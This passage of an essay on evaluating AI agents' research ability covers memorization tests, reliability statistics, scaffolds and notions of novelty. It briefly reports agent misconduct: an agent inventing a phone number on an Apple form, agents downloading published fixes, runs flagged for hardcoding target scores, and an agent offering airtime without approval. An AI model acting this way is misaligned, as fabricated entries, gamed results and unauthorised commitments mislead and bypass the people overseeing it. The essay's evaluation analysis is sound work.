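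Some matches are only common phrases, so Aerni and colleagues added two comparisons. Human-written texts of the same kinds overlapped with text on the web much less, except where the writers had plagiarized outright. When the models wrote news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before the training cutoff as for events after it. Memorization of particular documents must explain much of that difference, because the style of news articles is the same in both cases.

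The models date from 2024 and the texts are prose, so the percentages don't apply to today's coding agents. The method could, but it would miss most code translated from another language. If Lattner is right that Claude translated parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust, an exact search would find almost nothing, because hardly any lines of C or C++ are identical in Rust.

### Tasks newer than the training data

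Hua and colleagues relied on the training cutoff to rule out memorized solutions in ResearchCodeBench (2025). The benchmark has 212 programming tasks from machine-learning papers of 2024 and 2025. In each task, the model reads the paper and the surrounding code, then fills in a missing piece that implements the paper's new idea. The best of more than 30 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, got 37.3% right.

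Such a benchmark quickly becomes outdated. Training data for a model released in late 2026 may well include those papers and their code, so a high score now would be weaker evidence of research ability than it was in 2025. RECLAIM uses newer papers but has the same problem a year later. Unpublished papers, which Kirgis and colleagues used, are the safest choice, but using them requires the authors' cooperation.

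Even a task kept completely secret can rely on known methods. A paper from this year may apply a trick from 2018 to a new kind of data, and a model that recalls the trick already has most of the solution. Similarly, in the news articles that Aerni and colleagues studied, those about events after the cutoff still had roughly half as much overlap with older web text as those about familiar events.

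A correct answer that dates from after a model's training cutoff may also be a lucky guess, and training affects how often models guess well. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences with specified effects. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a known answer that dated from after the model's cutoff. The researchers varied the number of "monofacts", or facts that occurred exactly once in the training set. Training sets with more monofacts consistently led to more discoveries, and the variety of the training data didn't explain the effect.

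Their explanation starts from the Good–Turing estimate in statistics. If many species appear only once in a naturalist's sample, the sample probably missed many more. Let μ be the number of monofacts (statements that appear exactly once in training) divided by the number of training documents, where each document contains one statement. If a model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often statements really occur, then a fraction of about μ of its output will be statements that were not in its training data.

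Some of those statements are plausible candidates and the others are arbitrary falsehoods. Suppose that each candidate has a chance between α and β of being true, and that a fraction ρ of the unseen output consists of arbitrary falsehoods. If we leave out the corrections for poor calibration and limited data, the expected share of discoveries D satisfies

α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ D ≤ βμ

With μ = 0.2, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, for example, discoveries make up between 2.5% and 10% of the output, and at least half of the unseen statements are false. A model that never guessed would make no discoveries and no false statements of this kind.

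If an agent passes a test on material from after its training cutoff, it can't have remembered the answer, but its method could still be anywhere from a derivation to a good guess near known facts. Testers should report the agent's wrong proposals along with the correct ones, because the wrong ones help distinguish derivation from guessing. An agent with a fast verifier can discard its wrong guesses before anyone sees them.

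### Tasks with changed rules

A tester who can't find a new task can alter an old one. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues changed an assumption in each of 11 familiar tasks. One of the changed tasks was addition in base 9 instead of base 10. In base 9 the digits stop at 8, so 27 + 62 is 100, because 7 + 2 gives 0 and carries 1, and so does 2 + 6 + 1. This is the method taught in school with only the base changed. GPT-4 and other models of the time did better than chance on the changed tasks but substantially and consistently worse than on the originals, so they had learned some of the general method but relied heavily on their knowledge of the familiar case.

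Two years later, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, altered 279 hard competition problems so that the usual method no longer worked. The accuracy of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell by about 16 percentage points. Some of the errors came from applying the old method without noticing that it no longer fitted, as we would expect if the method was recalled rather than worked out. These models are now old, so we can infer little about current ones from the size of the drop.

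A useful change to the spacecraft task has to break the existing code or design. Stronger gravity or a side wind would make the task look different, but the landing program learns from scores, so the same code can adapt to the new physics. Such a change would test how general the learning program is, and the agent wouldn't have to do anything.

Suppose the simulator gives low scores to soft landings and high scores to crashes, and the instructions mention this. The usual update makes choices more probable when the score R is above the average b, so copied code would train the craft to crash. Replacing (R − b) with (b − R) fixes this. An agent that recalls the design and understands the score's role in it should be able to make this change.

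Suppose instead that an engine won't fire if it has fired in the last two seconds, and that the instruments don't show when it last fired. The best engine to fire can then differ between two moments with the same height, speed and tilt. The policy π(a | s) chooses an engine using only the current readings, so it can't tell those moments apart however long it trains. A good agent would notice that progress had stalled, find out why, and add the time since each engine last fired to the readings in s. An agent with only a remembered design would be more likely to change the step size or double the number of flights.

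The second change tests understanding much better, although even here the remedy, giving the policy some memory, is a standard textbook technique. Success would show that the agent hadn't simply recalled a complete solution, but it could still have recalled each part and worked out only which part the problem needed.

Changed rules also make tasks harder for people, who would add more slowly in base 9. Wu and colleagues checked separately that the models had understood the new rule, which helps, but the fairest comparison is with how much worse skilled people do after the same change. An agent can also write a short program for base 9 and run it, or train the spacecraft, watch it crash and investigate, so its first answer matters less than what it does after a failure. Evaluators could check the log of the run to see whether the agent diagnosed the problem or tried settings until one worked.

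Another approach is to describe the same problem in different words. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite well-known discoveries as puzzles without the field's terminology, and models have to reconstruct the technical solution. For the spacecraft, a tester might describe a black box with eight dials and four buttons that returns a number at the end of each session. This blocks recall that depends on particular words, but a model could still recognize the structure of the problem, as an expert would, and that is hard to tell from deriving the solution.

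A model can also perform a task without learning the principle behind it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to predict the motion of planets and then tested whether it had learned the underlying law. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that it hadn't. The model came up with a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system. It had trained on orbits rather than on the whole web, so the result doesn't apply to today's agents. But it shows why a tester should ask for the underlying law as well as a planet's next position.

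### Models trained only on old text

All of these tests have to work around a training set that contains nearly everything. The radical alternative is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and see whether it can arrive at later ideas. Telling a modern model to forget is not a substitute, because the later knowledge is still in the network. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), for example, uses prompts stating that the model's memory ends on December 31 of a given year.

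In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Digital computers didn't exist then, so the model can't have memorized any computer code. They gave models of this kind a standard test of Python programming, with a few example functions to learn from and 100 attempts at each problem, and compared them with models of the same design trained on text from the web.

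The old-text models did far worse, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct solutions were single lines or small changes to one of the examples. In the most interesting one, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but with 100 attempts, a one-character change could also be luck.

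Missing code does not explain the whole gap. Scanned books and newspapers are full of transcription errors, and talkie also trails its modern twin on general knowledge tests. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on those tests.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. Zhang writes that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, and lists wrong dates in archives and digitization errors among the difficulties. This is a serious problem for a test of discovery, because one misdated physics textbook could contain the answer.

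Researchers have therefore built tests to detect the leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) questions its model about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after the cutoff reveal a leak. The model may also have learned about earlier events from modern accounts, and correct answers about those events don't rule this out.

Another common check measures how surprising text about successive years is to a model, on the theory that surprise should rise after the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which concerns a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff in 1840, reports scores on a measure of this kind. Four general models with no cutoff scored between 0.99 and 1.01, as they should, but a model trained on a collection that included the test text scored 1.09. Training on older text in general can evidently produce a rise, so a rise doesn't establish that a model's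 knowledge stops at the intended date.

The best-known proposal for such a model comes from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a language model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Hassabis regards this as a test for artificial general intelligence.

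Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something close to it. According to Zhang, Hla trained a model, Machina Mirabilis, only on text from before 1900. He then gave it observations that later led to quantum mechanics and relativity, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Most of the time it failed, producing sentences that sounded like the physics of the period but did not connect the observations.

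Such failures are weak evidence about current AI, because the models are so small. A companion model, *GPT-1905*, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The Opus 4 models before Opus 4.5 were much more capable than that. Carlini found that they could barely produce a working C compiler, even though people had been publishing compilers for decades, so there is no reason to expect a weaker model to discover general relativity.

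In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that the obstacle is the structure of language models, not size. He grants that a modern model might derive the consequences of Einstein's theory of gravity from Einstein's assumptions. But he thinks the assumptions themselves required a jump, a new explanation that neither logic nor the scarce data of the time could supply, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of making it. Einstein did have few observations to go on, but the conclusion about language models is too strong. The models that Uzunoglu and colleagues trained made correct guesses that their data had not settled, so they have some capacity for informed conjecture. Whether that capacity can extend from guessing a chemical formula to devising a theory of gravity is an open question, and arguments about structure are unlikely to answer it.

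If a larger model did pass the 1911 test, the details of the prompt would matter a great deal. Hla's prompts included Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator who can't tell gravity from acceleration. That was one of the main steps toward general relativity, and Einstein had published the principle behind it in 1907, so even an ideal 1911 model would have that principle in its training data. The tester would also be choosing the puzzle with a century of hindsight, when most physicists in 1911 were working on something else.

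## What a single success shows

Even when a task is new and no answer has leaked, a demonstration is usually one run that somebody chose to publish. More runs would show how often the agent succeeds, but not whether success on the task is evidence of research ability.

### What "one-shot" can mean

When people call a success one-shot, they may mean any of four things:

- The user gave one instruction and then left the agent alone. The agent may have written and discarded dozens of versions before it finished.
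- The agent had one attempt. Nobody had run it on the task before.
- The developer reported one attempt. There may have been others.
- No person corrected the agent. Someone may still have restarted a crashed machine, or written the tests that exposed the agent's mistakes.

A demonstration can fit only some of these descriptions. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that built a breathing-exercise app and got it into Apple's App Store. They ran the whole task once, after two rehearsals that stopped before submission. People also intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or technical faults and once because the agent lost track of where its login details were.

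The most useful definition of a one-shot success is a working result from one instruction, without human correction. This definition doesn't limit the number of attempts, so the developer has to state that number separately.

### What a developer should disclose

To interpret a success, readers need to know:

- How many runs there were, including failures, abandoned runs and rehearsals.
- The exact instruction and any earlier versions of it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found that many models did worse when the same instruction came in different words. A developer who rewrites the prompt until a run works is in effect making more attempts.
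- The scaffold, the model's settings, and what the agent could reach. When Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, let agents use the web in early tests of bug fixing, 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix. They discarded those runs and cut off the network.
- The tests and other feedback that people supplied, such as the test suites behind Claude's C compiler.
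- The budget in time, money and computing. The App Store project cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app took only $25 of that. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review.
- Each human intervention, with the reason for it.
- Who chose the task, and whether they chose it before or after learning what the agent could do.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend several of these disclosures. They also want evaluators to state exactly which ability a run is meant to test, and to publish the logs. Almost every similar project they surveyed lacked a clear statement of the ability, a record of interventions, public logs, or an account of costs.

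Logs can show problems that aren't visible in the final result. The agent invented a phone number to fill in a field on Apple's form. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team found out only by reading the logs.

The number of failures is probably the easiest item to leave out. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can likewise submit many AI-written papers for peer review and mention only the accepted ones.

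### How often would it succeed again?

Let *p* be the probability that a run succeeds. At 95% one-sided confidence, the lower bound on *p* is the value at which the observed result would have had only a 5% chance of happening. With one success in one run, that chance is *p* itself, so the bound is 5%. A single success is therefore compatible with an agent that fails 19 times out of 20, although the true success rate may well be 90%.

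If all *n* runs succeed, the lowest success rate not ruled out at the 5% level is the value of *p* for which *p*ⁿ = 0.05. This limit rises quickly over the first few successes and then slowly.

| Successes, with no failures | Lowest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

The spacecraft landed softly in 97 of 100 flights, which shows that the program controlling it works well. But all 100 flights used the one program the agent wrote, so they give us only one sample of how reliably the agent writes such programs.

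The table also assumes that nobody picked the run because it succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time and a developer runs it 20 times. The probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the developer publishes only the best run, readers will probably see a success from an agent that fails 90% of the time. The same thing happens without any concealment when 20 people each try the agent once and only those who get a working program post about it.

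Researchers therefore use two measures besides the average success rate. One is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, usually written pass@k, and the other is the probability that all *k* succeed, written pass^k. If *p* is known, these are 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and *p*ᵏ. In practice we have to estimate them from *m* runs, of which *c* succeeded. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the formulas:

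at least one of k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

all k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *m*. The formulas count how many of all possible groups of *k* runs have at least one success or only successes.

Suppose the user asks for the landing program ten times and gets six that work, a success rate of 60%. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. Four of these groups contain only failures, so the estimated chance that the agent succeeds at least once in three runs is 116/120, or 97%. Twenty groups contain only successes, so the estimated chance that it succeeds all three times is 20/120, or 17%.

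Whether a single success or the success rate matters more depends on how easily someone can recognize a success. Anyone can test a landing program, and a computer can check a formal proof, so failed runs cost only money and one success is enough. Many discoveries are like this. But if nobody can check the conclusion of an agent's experiment, a wrong answer looks much like a right one, and the agent has to be right nearly every time to be useful.

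According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), a high chance of at least one success can be a reason to try training a model further, but it neither predicts nor limits how reliable the model will become. It is still sometimes taken as a sign of what the model could do reliably with more training.

### Evidence from repeated runs

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bugs and other issues from real software projects. They ran each task ten times for every combination of model, scaffold and settings. In one combination, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and 15.5% in all five. So on more than a third of the tasks, a single run could have shown either success or failure.

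If every task had been equally hard, a 34.4% success rate would have produced at least one success in five attempts on 88% of tasks and five successes on only 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the model almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. A single success is therefore better evidence about the task at hand than the 5% limit suggests, provided we already know that the agent tends to be consistent.

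The runs usually diverged early, often within the first few percent of the text, and small differences then led to different strategies. Setting the model to always choose its most probable next word didn't remove the randomness, though in theory it should. For DeepSWE-preview in another scaffold, that setting also lowered the success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. Even scores averaged over all 500 tasks varied between runs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, which is as large as many of the improvements developers announce.

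Those models are weaker than today's leaders, but the gap persists in newer ones. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), agents attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but only 17.60% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 was the most reliable, solving 47.53% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth in average success, at 58.31%, but solved 46.89% every time. Comparing only each model's best runs would make Kimi-K3 look like the strongest of the three.

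*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in simulated office work. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 68.2% of tasks in an average run, 84.0% at least once in three runs, and 50.0% in all three. One task was to rearrange a television schedule. The agent did everything right in one run, but in the other two it offered airtime to an advertiser before getting the sales manager's approval. These figures probably exaggerate unreliability in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed during development.

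Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 to look for improvement over time, with five runs per task on two benchmarks. Overall reliability rose only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is its success rate. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds, 0 for one that succeeds half the time, and 1 again for one that always fails. An agent that progresses from never solving a task to sometimes solving it therefore gets a lower consistency score. This may partly explain why small models often did as well as large ones on consistency, though Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task.

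None of these benchmarks involves research. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) comes closer. It takes five papers from leading 2025 conferences, removes each paper's new method, and tests whether an agent can beat the older methods that remain in the code. A GPT-5 agent had three runs on each task and beat the best older method in 1 of the 15 runs. In that run, it also beat the paper's own method.

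A developer who published only that run could truthfully announce that its agent had outdone a paper honored as a "spotlight" at ICML. The agent's average results were much worse. On a scale where the published methods score 1, it averaged 0.39 across all runs and 0.76 when only the best run for each task was counted.

The successful run is also less impressive when you look at its two scores separately. The agent beat the published method by 27% on one but fell 13% short on the other, where it did worse than even the older method. It came out ahead only when Garikaparthi and colleagues averaged the two.

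### The same model in another scaffold

A success depends on both the model and its scaffold. Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026), in *DeltaML-Bench*, measured how much the scaffold matters in machine learning experiments. Each of their 48 tasks gives the agent a recent paper with its code, data and published score, and the agent has to beat that score. They ran two models, both now old, in a plain scaffold and in their own scaffold, ARG. In ARG, the agent explores several approaches, returns to an earlier version when one fails, and analyzes its failures before trying again.

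| Share of runs that beat the published score | Plain, 6 hours | ARG, 6 hours | Plain, 12 hours | ARG, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.4% | 33.9% | 15.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.5% | 30.2% | 22.9% | 19.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4 looks like the better experimenter with the plain scaffold, but GPT-5 looks better with ARG. ARG helped GPT-5 enormously but had mixed effects on Claude, so we can't simply call it a better scaffold.

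The share of tasks solved at least once also depends on the number of runs. Each task got 24 hours, split into four runs of 6 hours or two of 12. GPT-5 with ARG succeeded in a larger share of the 12-hour runs, but the share of tasks it solved at least once fell from 62.5% to 56.2% because it had only two tries at each. Someone who wants a reliable assistant would therefore prefer the longer runs, unlike someone who wants as many improvements as possible.

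Any gain over the published score counted as a success, however small, even though machine learning results often vary a little by chance. In each combination of model, scaffold and run length, the five tasks with the largest gains accounted for 58% to 98% of the total improvement. Moukpe and colleagues also checked for cheating, such as writing the desired score into the code. They flagged up to 47.9% of Claude's runs in the plain scaffold but none in ARG. They didn't measure how often the checks were wrong.

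The scaffold seems to matter much less for fixing bugs. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds and also repeated runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. Most earlier studies didn't repeat their runs, so many reported gains from better scaffolds may be luck.

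The exceptions involved OpenCode, one of the three scaffolds, which trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model and led another scaffold by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. It may have trailed with the Qwen model because it doesn't ask the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of at most 8 points between three scaffolds, but one used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, so two successes that look identical can differ greatly in how many tokens they took.

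These findings don't contradict DeltaML-Bench. GPT-5's rise from 9.4% to 33.9% is much larger than the usual difference between repeated runs. DeltaML-Bench's tasks were longer and more open than most bug fixes, and ARG adds a search strategy that none of the scaffolds in Liu and Han's study has. Its models were also older, and newer ones may need less guidance. Nobody has established how much each of these differences contributed to the gain.

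### From success to research ability

Even perfect reliability on the landing program wouldn't show that the agent could have invented the method. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a success should change our belief about what kind of ability an agent has.

Suppose we start with a 20% belief that the agent can do research and an 80% belief that it can only reproduce known methods. Landing the spacecraft is routine, so perhaps a system that can do research would succeed 90% of the time and a mere reproducer 80% of the time. After one success, the probability that the agent can do research is

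(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 = 22%

The success is real, and the belief has hardly moved. Now suppose the task needs a method that nobody knows yet. Good researchers often fail at such tasks, so give the system that can do research a 30% chance and the reproducer a 1% chance of stumbling on the answer. One success now raises the belief to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.06 / 0.068 = 88%

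A success is stronger evidence of research ability the more that ability raises the chance of success. The ratio of the chance with research ability to the chance without it is 1.125 for the spacecraft and 30 for the task with no known method. These probabilities are guesses, but the size of the difference doesn't depend much on their exact values. The choice of task therefore matters more than the success itself. Before being impressed, we should ask how likely a system with no research ability would have been to succeed.

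| Evidence | Chance if the agent can do research | Chance if it can only reproduce | Belief afterwards (from 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spacecraft success | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| Ten spacecraft successes in ten runs | 35% | 11% | 45% |
| One success with no known method | 30% | 1% | 88% |
| At least one success in 20 runs, with no known method | 99.9% | 18% | 58% |
| One success, with a 20% chance that the method was known after all | 42% | 17% | 38% |

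Ten spacecraft successes in a row raise the belief that a system has research ability from 20% to 45%, but only because of the guess that a reproducer is slightly less reliable. If both kinds of system succeed 90% of the time, even a million successes leave the belief at 20%.

Hidden attempts weaken the evidence much more on the hard task. If the developer made 20 runs and showed only a success, the reproducer had 20 chances to get lucky, and the belief rises only to 58%. Doubt about the training data has an even larger effect: a 20% chance that the solution was known and the agent could have recalled it lowers the belief from 88% to 38%. Establishing what was in the model's training data can therefore be more informative than repeating the run.

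The calculation allows only two kinds of agent, but a real agent may be good at some stages of research and poor at others. If an agent found an unknown method for a goal that somebody else set, that would be strong evidence that it can find methods, but weaker evidence that it could have chosen the goal.

### The case for small samples

Some projects are too expensive to repeat often. Each C compiler cost nearly $20,000, so the 59 straight successes needed to establish a 95% success rate would cost about $1.2 million. Kapoor and colleagues argue that such projects are still worth running, and call them open-world evaluations. These use a few long, messy, realistic tasks. People read the logs closely and may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

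They mainly argue that evaluators need large samples only to measure average performance. To learn the most an agent can do, an evaluator should give it a generous budget and help it past accidents such as a crashed server. Such a test gives early warning, because something that works today only under favorable conditions may soon be routine. For example, after their agent published its app, they gave Apple four weeks' notice that app stores might face many automated submissions.

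They also think ordinary benchmarks have their own bias. If a task is precise enough to score automatically, a company can train a model on it, so a model with a high benchmark score may not do as well on messier work.

This is a good argument for claims about what is possible. If someone says that agents can't build a C compiler that compiles Linux, one such compiler refutes them, whatever the success rate. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a single success says little about a typical attempt when the chance of success is low, and that a few runs can't rank models. They recommend reporting success rates for a given budget along with the best result when researchers can afford it.

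Small samples also give evaluators time to read what the agent did, which bears more directly on research ability. They might find that it copied a design, or that it noticed an unexpected result, proposed a cause and tested it. Such details can distinguish the two kinds of agent in the Bayes calculation far better than another nine successes on the same routine task. But evaluators can still miss things in the logs, since one long run can produce hundreds of millions of tokens.

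A claim that something is possible also has to describe what actually happened. Human help makes this difficult, because an evaluator who removes an "incidental" obstacle may be supplying part of the ability being tested. Kapoor and colleagues counted a crash in the scaffold as a technical fault and the forgotten login details as the agent's failure. Both decisions seem reasonable, but readers can check them only because the team recorded them.

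### What a single failure shows

The same arithmetic applies to a single failure. One failure in one run is compatible, at 95% one-sided confidence, with a success rate as high as 95%. Failure on a hard task is also weak evidence about which kind of ability an agent has, because people who can do research fail at hard tasks too. With the figures above, failing on the task with no known method lowers the probability that the agent has research ability from 20% to 15%. If a poor scaffold had halved the chances of success for both kinds of agent, the probability would fall only to 18%.

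Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gives an example of a poor scaffold hiding a model's ability. The model had a small working memory of 20,480 tokens and eight minutes per attempt. With the original scaffold, it fully solved 43 of 169 programming tasks. Lewis then changed the scaffold to shorten old tool outputs as the memory filled up and to step in when the agent repeated itself or stalled, and the same model solved 72.

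Repeated failures are poor evidence that a model lacks an ability if every run has the same handicap. On the graph and molecular tasks in DeltaML-Bench, GPT-5 failed in all 28 of its six-hour runs with the plain scaffold, which would normally suggest a success rate of about 10% at most. With ARG, 5 of 28 runs succeeded. The 28 failures were therefore good evidence of how GPT-5 performs with the plain scaffold, but poor evidence of its ability in general.

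To support a claim that an agent can't do something, evaluators need to rule out other explanations for its failure one at a time. Garikaparthi and colleagues did this for their research tasks. They gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and another $10, and the results didn't improve. They told the agent the main idea of the published method, and it still didn't beat the older methods. Newer models in two commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, were also unreliable. Adding a tool for running experiments in parallel made the results worse. In one run, the agent saw empty logs from three training jobs, assumed the jobs had failed, and canceled them after 52 minutes.

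The runs with hints are the most informative, because they show where the agent failed. In one, the agent described the suggested method correctly, but the part of its program meant to generate extra training data never produced any, so the problem was implementation rather than a lack of ideas. But $10 to $20 per run is a tiny budget for research, so these results don't rule out success with much more money.

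Shortage of money is a less likely explanation for the rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, because the agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. The researchers recorded all three of their interventions: repairing the scaffold, extending the deadline by a day, and asking for clearer writing. They made five runs on two research questions, counting two pilot runs and the check with a second model. That is enough to show that the failures weren't a single accident, but not to estimate how often such agents would fail on other questions.

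## What it means for a method to be new

In the Bayes calculation, a success was the strongest evidence of research ability when the task needed a method that nobody knew yet. To apply this to a real case, we must decide whether a method is new, and "new" has several meanings. An idea can be new to an agent but already known to others, and a program can be new as a whole even if all its parts are known.

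### New to whom

The usual starting point is a distinction that the philosopher Margaret Boden draws in *Precis of The creative mind* (1994). An idea is P-creative (P for "psychological") if it is new to the mind that produced it, and H-creative (H for "historical") if nobody has had it before.

If a student who has never heard of policy gradients works out the spacecraft's update rule alone, her idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because Williams published the rule in 1992. Williams's idea was H-creative if nobody had it earlier. A historian could still disprove that by finding the rule in an older notebook, but this wouldn't change whether the idea was new to Williams.

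An idea is new to an agent if it was not in the model's training data, the instructions or anything the agent read during the run. Tests for recall try to establish this. A journal or a patent office cares whether anyone has had the idea before, since the world gains little from a second invention of the same thing. Someone judging an agent's ability should care more about whether the idea was new to the agent.

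A method can also be new to only some people. A technique can be standard in statistics but unknown in robotics, and a laboratory can know a method for years without publishing it.

### New at what level

How much of a method is new is a separate matter. A program that differs from the standard spacecraft lander could differ at any of five levels:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| A setting | A smaller step size α |
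| A combination | The usual learner joined to a known training schedule, in which flights start close to the pad and gradually move further away |
| A changed component | In place of the average score b, a prediction of the score from the craft's height, speed and tilt |
| A new component | An alarm that takes over the engines when a crash looks likely |
| A new way of posing the problem | Learning how the craft moves, instead of how to fly it, and then calculating when to fire each engine |

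Versions of all five are old, so an agent that used them would contribute nothing historically new, though some might be new to the agent. A higher level also doesn't mean a better program, since a well-chosen step size can easily help more than a new component.

The levels also depend on how finely we divide a method. Neural networks consist of additions and multiplications, so at that level every new component is a combination of old parts. The complaint that an agent "only recombined" known things therefore means little until we decide how large a part is. A sensible size is the published technique, roughly what a researcher would cite. By that standard, a component that nobody has published counts as new, even though it consists of known operations.

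### Three kinds of creativity

Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) divides creativity into combinational, exploratory and transformational forms, and argues that AI can model all three.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. One example is using file compression for the seemingly unrelated task of identifying who wrote an anonymous text. A compression program saves space by storing repeated phrases only once, so two similar texts take up less room compressed together than two different ones. A compression program alone is therefore enough to compare an anonymous text with samples from several authors.

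Exploratory creativity finds something new within accepted rules. Suppose a programmer assumes that sorting a list means comparing items two at a time. There are many ways to do this, and merge sort, which sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves, is one of the best. Inventing it took ingenuity, but it stays within the rule. Mathematicians have proved that any method limited to such comparisons needs at least about 18.5 million of them, in the worst case, to sort a million items.

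Transformational creativity changes the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. For example, a program can sort six-digit numbers without comparing any two of them. It drops each number into one of ten bins according to its last digit, collects the bins in order, and repeats this for the other five digits from right to left. Sorting a million numbers this way takes six million placements, far fewer than the number of comparisons that any comparison-based method needs in the worst case.

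Machines were sorting punched cards by digit decades before anyone programmed a merge sort. Sorting by digit is transformational only for someone who had assumed that sorting requires comparison, so whether an idea is transformational depends on whose assumptions we start from.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

A program that rediscovers an old result is a good test for these definitions, because the result is certainly not new in history. In the late 1970s Pat Langley began BACON, a series of programs that searched for laws in tables of numbers. Their best-known success was rediscovering Kepler's third law of planetary motion, which relates a planet's distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit, P.

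The core of the method is three rules. If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, compute their product. If a quantity stays the same, report it as a law. Here is how they work for three made-up planets:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

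A planet's distance D and period P rise together, so the program computes the ratio D/P. The ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. This product rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies the two to get D³/P², which is 1 for every planet. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, which is Kepler's law.

A later version also found forms of the ideal gas law and Coulomb's law, according to *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*. This version could combine several experiments and learn to ignore irrelevant variables.

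In Boden's terms, the law was new to the program, which contained no astronomy, and the search was exploratory. But someone had already chosen distance and period as the quantities to compare. *Beloften en teleurstellingen van artificiële intelligentie voor wetenschappelijke ontdekkingen*, a Dutch article on AI's promises and disappointments in scientific discovery, objects that BACON didn't use the data the historical discoverers had, and that generalizing from a table doesn't match how they worked. Kepler needed the planets' distances from the sun, which astronomers had to calculate from observations made on a moving Earth, using a sun-centered theory.

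Little is left to find once the two columns are given. If we consider only laws in which a power of D is proportional to a power of P, with whole-number powers up to four, there are just 11 possibilities, and a person could try them all in an afternoon.

*Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports an experiment that supports BACON's defenders. Fourteen people received the same kind of data as BACON without being told what the numbers were. Four found the law and a fifth came very close. They searched mainly among possible formulas, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. So people also perform the step that BACON automated when they look for laws, and most of the participants failed at it.

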